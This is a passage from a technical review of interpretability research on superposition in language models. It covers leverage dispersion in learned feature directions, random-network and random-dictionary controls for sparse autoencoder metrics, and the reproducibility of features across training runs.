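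For each matrix, they calculated the average squared interference under the best possible linear readout and divided it by the Welch bound. The Welch bound is the minimum for any linear readout, tied or not, that is scaled to read each feature at its full value.

The random sets were within 0.05 per cent of this minimum, so being near it is not evidence of training. All 40 trained matrices had higher ratios, from 1.0055 to 1.2018, so they had about 0.5 to 20 per cent more interference than random directions.

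The reason lies in the quantity hᵢ, which determines feature i's interference under the best linear readout, 1/hᵢ − 1. Borobia and colleagues call hᵢ the leverage of the feature. Writing c for the average leverage, d/n, they show that the total interference exceeds the minimum by exactly

the sum over all features of (hᵢ − c)² / (c²hᵢ)

The excess grows as the leverages spread out. This spread is leverage dispersion, and random directions have almost none.

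The average interference can hide large differences between individual features. With 32,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the average leverage is 0.128, and a feature with that leverage has a total squared interference of 6.8. A feature with half that leverage has 14.6. But if 100 features had half the average leverage and the rest shared the remainder equally, the average interference would rise by less than 0.2 per cent.

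Three dictionaries for Pythia-160m showed a similar effect. They had 5.3, 42.7 and 85.3 directions per dimension, but their interference ratios were almost the same, at 1.067, 1.075 and 1.073. Over the same range, the standard deviation of the leverages rose from 28 to 47 per cent of their mean. Across all 40 matrices, it was between 9 and 47 per cent of the mean, compared with 0.5 to 2 per cent in the random sets.

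Low leverage also limits how many features can be active at once. Borobia and colleagues calculated a number of active features at which, for at least one feature, every linear readout with a bias is certain to fail on some combination. This number was 13 to 45 for the trained matrices, 4 to 40 lower than for their random controls. These are worst-case results, and the combinations that cause failure may never occur in practice.

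In other cases, large overlaps do no harm to the best linear readout. Suppose the first coordinate of every unit vector is √0.9. Let the remaining coordinates form a tight frame in the other d−1 dimensions, with a sum of zero over all n vectors. Two typical vectors then overlap by about 0.9, but the leverage of each is

1/n + (d−1)/n = d/n

All leverages are equal, so the average interference is at its minimum. The best linear readout removes the component that the vectors share. Guha's models with strongly overlapping vectors could have this geometry, but Borobia and colleagues did not measure token embeddings.

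To test whether fitting a sparse autoencoder creates leverage dispersion by itself, the study used dictionaries that the research group EleutherAI had trained on SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialised copy. The ratios were between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy and higher for the trained model in all ten layers, so the excess must reflect something the model learned, at least in this one pair of models. The excess also varied by layer. In Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the last layer.

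A set of directions with a higher ratio is not necessarily worse for the model, because the ratio weights every pair of features equally, while the error on real inputs depends on which features are active together. Dictionary columns that never activate also affect the ratio but do not affect any reconstruction.

In the small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained under the L⁴ loss, however, the learned directions did better than random ones in the worst case. With 200 dimensions and 400 features, a linear readout with a bias was guaranteed to handle up to eight active features with the learned directions, compared with five or six for random directions, depending on their scaling. Training the readout alone did not raise this limit, because it depends only on the directions.

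That advantage may not extend to the width of a language model. From 50 to 400 dimensions, the limit grew roughly as d^0.41 for learned directions and d^0.50 for random ones. If both trends continued, the two limits would be equal at about 3,000 dimensions. Borobia and colleagues warn against treating this as a prediction, because other curves fit the results at the four widths equally well and change the crossing point by a factor of two.

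### Structure among related features

Structure within a small group also has little effect on an average over the whole set. The seven days of the week, for example, form only 21 pairs. If all 21 pairs had an overlap of 1 in a set of 32,000 otherwise random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the mean-square overlap would rise by about 0.02 per cent.

Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that such structure needs its own explanation. He proposes testing someone's understanding of a layer's activations by having another person build a working substitute from the explanation alone. An explanation based on superposition would list the features and the inputs that activate them but allow any set of nearly orthogonal directions, so the person building the substitute could choose the directions at random.

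Mendel claims that this substitute would be less useful to the model, because the positions of the directions carry information. His main example is an earlier study by Engels and colleagues, who found the days of the week arranged on a circle in the correct order in language models. A general tendency for related features to overlap would not produce this order. He also points to two-dimensional maps of sparse autoencoder features, which group features by meaning. Random directions would not produce these groups. Larger autoencoders also often split one feature into several more specific ones that point in similar directions.

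A co-author of the Engels study replied that clear shapes were uncommon. The team had grouped features by how much their directions overlapped and inspected plots of 500 groups from GPT-2 small and about 2,000 from Mistral-7B. Most groups were not obviously interesting, and in Mistral-7B only the days and months stood out. The co-author added that the method might have missed other shapes, and agreed that the picture of features as independent, nearly orthogonal directions is wrong.

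Searching thousands of groups increases the chance of finding a pattern by accident. Seven points placed at random on a circle fall in weekday order about one time in 360, counting either direction and any starting day. But few groups have a natural circular order to match, and the twelve months are far less likely than the days to fall in order by chance. The circles are therefore good evidence of learned structure, though they don't show how much of a model has it.

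Other replies concerned what the superposition hypothesis already covers. Mendel had allowed that a more careful version might specify the correlations between features and leave everything else random. Scherlis, who otherwise supported the post, objected that this concedes the whole point. If "correlations" means the overlaps between directions, the objection holds exactly, because the table of overlaps WᵀW determines W up to a rotation of the whole space, so listing them all describes the arrangement but does not explain it.

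Correlations between the features' activity are properties of the data and could explain the arrangement. For example, the circle of months in Prieto and colleagues' word model also appeared in the statistics of the text. But the Engels team found interesting groups when they grouped features by overlap, and not when they grouped them by how often they were active together. Co-occurrence may therefore explain some shapes in language models but not others.

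Another commenter suggested a testable version of the hypothesis, in which the total interference each feature receives affects the model, but which features cause it does not. The commenter thought the circles and maps largely refute this version. Mean-square overlap and leverage would miss that evidence because they measure only the amount of interference.

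## Random controls for features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers often cite the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find as evidence that language models use superposition. But several common scores for these features fall only slightly when the language model or half of the SAE is random, so high scores don't show that training produced the features. Trained networks may still use superposition, and some other measurements do distinguish trained from random cases.

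### From a dictionary to superposition

An SAE's dictionary is the set of directions it can use. The encoder multiplies an activation vector h by a matrix, adds a bias and sets all but a few of the results, called latents, to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero latent by its dictionary direction and sums the products to approximate h. Training normally adjusts both the encoder and the decoder.

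In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 73,728 latents on a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B. With about 160 latents active at a time, it explained 85 per cent of the variance of the activation vectors. If most latents also respond to something a person can name, these results could be taken as evidence that the layer stores tens of thousands of features in superposition.

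The researcher chooses the number of latents before training, so that number is not evidence for this. The conclusion requires that the activations are sums of a few directions, that the SAE found those directions and not others that work about as well, and that the network learned them. An interpretable latent may still not be a feature the network uses. For example, a layer could store an object's colour as three numbers, and a large SAE could still have separate latents for turquoise, navy and dozens of other shades.

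Random controls can test parts of this inference. Randomising the network's weights shows whether a score depends on the network's training. Randomising the dictionary while keeping the real activations shows whether the score depends on learned directions. Replacing the inputs with noise shows whether the score depends on regularities in the data.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each SAE had 64 latents per dimension and kept 32 active. They compared the trained models with three random versions:

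- the model at its initial weights, before any training
- a model with all weights redrawn from a normal distribution, using the mean and variance of each trained matrix
- a model with redrawn weights that kept the trained embedding and output matrices

They also ran the trained models on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so a token had no consistent effect on the activations.

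To score interpretability, a language model read the texts that most strongly activated a latent and wrote an explanation. It then read texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect judgement.

For Pythia-6.9B, the results for trained and random models overlapped, while those for the noise inputs were near chance. The random models were also broadly closer than the noise inputs to the trained model on measures of reconstruction, such as explained variance. The gap in interpretability between trained and random models was larger for small models. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues earlier found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer transformers.

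Models with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more than models at their initial weights did, probably because redrawing preserved the size of the trained weights. One standard score measures how much of a model's predictive ability remains when the SAE's output replaces the activations. This score is meaningless for a random model, which has almost no predictive ability.

The trained and random models differed most clearly in the kind of latents they had. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. At layer 20 of a random model, for example, one latent responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and a company name. At layer 8 of the trained model, a latent responded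 to "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

Entropy alone does not identify learned features, because the noise inputs also produced latents that responded to many tokens, although the explanations of these latents scored poorly. In the random models, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse explanations. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many tokens and had good explanations. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and entropy is only an indirect measure of how abstract a latent is.

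### Why random networks have interpretable latents

Random geometry can account for the latents that respond to single tokens. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, twelve times the number of dimensions in the 6.9B model, but a random embedding matrix still gives each token a direction nearly orthogonal to the others. Only one token vector enters at each position, and the SAE has 262,144 latents, enough for five per token.

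Heap and colleagues suggest two ways such structure could survive or arise in later layers. First, random layers may preserve superposition already in the input. If h = Wx and the next layer multiplies by a random matrix A, the result is (AW)x, which has the same sparse features in new directions. Second, random layers may make their input look sparser than it was.

Heap and colleagues tested these ideas on synthetic data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. SAEs could reconstruct these data with far sparser latents than they needed for Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. The difference was much smaller after the data and the noise had each passed through a random two-layer network. In a similar test with GloVe word vectors, the random network made both the vectors and the matching noise easier to reconstruct sparsely. They leave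 open which explanation matters more in transformers.

The explanations have different consequences for superposition. If random layers preserve the input's structure, a random network holds more recoverable features than dimensions, though training has not arranged them. If random layers instead make activations look sparse, a good sparse reconstruction may not correspond to any underlying features.

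*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, also compared a trained Pythia-1B with a random copy. The trained model's SAEs did much better at sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents predict a property such as the sentiment of a text. Their interpretability scores were only slightly higher. Ordinary linear probes also do much worse on random models, so the gap in sparse probing may come from the network's activations rather than dictionary quality. The gap is still evidence that training made these properties easier to read.

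Two other tests in *SAEBench* gave conflicting results. SAEs from the trained model did better at removing spurious correlations, and those from the random model did better at making targeted changes to a probe's output. Chanin later found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that both tests were unreliable at their standard settings, and advised against using them.

### Recovering known features

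Korznikov and colleagues first tested whether SAEs find the right directions in synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made 20 features active on average. Each SAE also had 3,200 latents, with a target of 20 active. They counted a feature as recovered if its overlap with at least one dictionary direction was above 0.8.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, two current types of SAE, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 features. In a more realistic test, feature frequencies ranged from about one in 16 samples to one in 300,000. The SAEs then explained 71 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 297 features, or 9 per cent, and JumpReLU recovered 225, or 7 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

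An earlier version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* stated this result for SAEs in general. The ICML 2026 version restricts it to three of four types, because the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. On the SynthSAEBench data, where features are correlated, the average overlap between a true feature and its closest match ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 across SAE types, and TopK did best.

The 9 per cent figure is less dramatic when weighted by use, because with these frequencies the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 60 per cent of all activations. The task is also very hard for a single-layer encoder. The test had 100 dimensions, but by the formula of Li and colleagues for threshold readouts, identifying 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 840, even for a tied readout that uses the true directions.

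Nor is 71 per cent an especially good reconstruction here. Suppose a dictionary consists of random directions unrelated to the data. For an activation vector h of length one, keep the k directions with the largest overlaps, multiply each direction by its overlap, add the results and scale the sum by a fixed gain. If S is the sum of the k squared overlaps, the unscaled sum has a component S along h and a perpendicular part with squared length of about S. With the best gain, the share of the variance explained is about

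S/(1+S)

S is about 1.6 for the 20 largest of 3,200 overlaps in 100 dimensions, so this untrained dictionary explains a little over 60 per cent. The trained SAEs explained only slightly more, which makes their failure to find the features less surprising.

### Partly random SAEs on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues then compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines on layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In the frozen decoder baseline, the dictionary directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder is trained. In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, are random and fixed, while the thresholds and decoder are trained. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, each direction can move during training but must keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

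The paper's headline comparison gives an interpretability score of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the trained SAEs. For sparse probing with a single latent, the scores are 0.69 for the baselines and 0.72 for the trained SAEs. For causal editing they are 0.73 and 0.72, with the baseline slightly ahead. The last two baseline scores come from different baselines, as these results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

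| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder in the table has directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations. When its directions were instead drawn uniformly from the sphere, it explained 43 per cent of the variance. The formula above predicts 41 per cent for this layer and 30 per cent for the Llama layer, where Korznikov and colleagues measured 27 to 29 per cent. Fully trained SAEs explained 81 to 89 per cent across the three layers tested, far more than chance alignment can account for. Explained variance therefore distinguishes learned from random dictionaries here, but the synthetic test shows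 that it doesn't guarantee that individual features are correct.

A latent's interpretability score depends on when it is active, which is determined by the trained encoder, so high scores with a random decoder don't mean that random latents are interpretable. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control. About 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Some random projections of real activations are therefore easy to describe, but many are not.

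The soft-frozen decoder had a mean interpretability score of 0.88, but it is further from random than an overlap of 0.8 suggests. A direction with that overlap can have a perpendicular component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which training can point anywhere. It can therefore reach an overlap of 0.6 with a feature unrelated to its starting direction, which is about 29 times the standard deviation of a random overlap in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that an arbitrary feature lies within the permitted range of any latent, which rules out an exact match but still allows a large partial one.

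They also tightened the limit to a minimum overlap of 0.95, which still allows a perpendicular component of 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The single-latent probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

The causal-editing test swaps latent values between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, all SAEs scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama, one frozen decoder that explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. In those layers, a small gap between the control and the trained SAE mainly shows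 that even the trained SAE edits poorly.

"Match" is also a loose description of the results. With three training runs per condition, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of single-latent probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing, though the probing gaps were small. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a given concept by chance.

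TopK recovered far more features than the other types in the synthetic test, but its frozen versions remained competitive on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is specific to the synthetic data. Another possible explanation is that these metrics can't detect better recovery.

### Agreement between training runs

Researchers have no list of the true features in real activations, but they can train two SAEs from different random starting weights and compare their dictionaries. If the data determine the feature directions, both runs should find the same ones.

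*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE can have zero reconstruction loss without recovering any true feature. Suppose the true features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one is active at a time. A dictionary with the directions (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 can reconstruct both perfectly, using two latents for each, but none of its directions matches a feature. A limit of one active latent would rule out this dictionary, but a limit of two wouldn't.

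Comparing sparse autoencoders from different training runs requires a random baseline, because every direction, even a random one, has a closest match in a large dictionary. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) measured agreement between runs relative to what random dictionaries would give. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between the runs' decoder directions was still within 1.5 per cent of the random value. Longer training raised this similarity, but agreement on when latents were active and on their effects lagged behind.

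Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found the same delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between runs rose for more than 1,000 passes. The average overlap between each feature and its closest match in the other run eventually reached 0.73, 2.44 times the random value. On Pythia-410M, long enough training gave 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value.

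These ratios are not comparable across models, because the maximum ratio depends on the random value. In the small transformer, which has 128 dimensions, the random value is about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would reach a ratio of only 3.3. In Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, the random value is roughly 0.1, so identical dictionaries would reach about 10. Pythia-410M has the larger ratio even though its average overlap is lower, at roughly a half. Liu also found that restarting inactive latents briefly raised agreement to 0.888 before it fell again, so a high value early in training can be an artefact of the procedure.

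Other studies report different levels of agreement. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30 per cent of features recurred across runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that suitable training choices can raise average agreement to about 0.80. For Pythia-160M, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports scores of 0.82 for ReLU SAEs, 0.78 for TopK SAEs and 0.51 for an SAE based on matching pursuit. Random dictionaries of the same sizes would have closest overlaps of only about 0.12 to 0.14.

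Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable latents, those that recur across runs, carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. They may not be noise, though, because together they occupy subspaces that do recur. Different runs seem to yield different directions within the same subspace, so a researcher can identify the subspace but not a unique set of features in it.

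### Testing the tools or testing superposition

One could read these controls as undermining the case for superposition in language models. If a random network yields latents that score as well as a trained network's, and a half-random SAE scores nearly as well as a trained one, the scores alone can't support any claim about what the network learned. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues also found that choices in the scoring procedure can affect interpretability scores more than differences between the features do, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

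But a test that gives the same result for trained and random models does not show that the models are the same. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs miss what training adds. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves. A poor dictionary also would not show that a network lacks superposition, because most SAEs failed to find superposition even in the synthetic data, which was built to contain it.

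Agreement between runs is better evidence that the directions come from the activations, because random dictionaries would share almost no directions. If 30 per cent of 131,000 latents recur in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the shared directions outnumber the dimensions by more than nine to one. But a network that stores colour as three numbers could also produce recurring latents for many shades, so recurring directions need not all be separate features of the network.

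Agreement between two SAEs also does not show that the network learned the directions they share. Two SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights might both find its token vectors, because the weights fix those vectors and the same tokens recur throughout the text. Measuring agreement on such a transformer, separately for latents that respond to one token and those that respond to many, would help distinguish learned features from those present without training.

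Borobia and colleagues compared leverage between a trained model and its random copy. Their comparison covers the whole dictionary, so it can't identify which latents are learned. It also doesn't test Mendel's claim that the positions of related features carry information.
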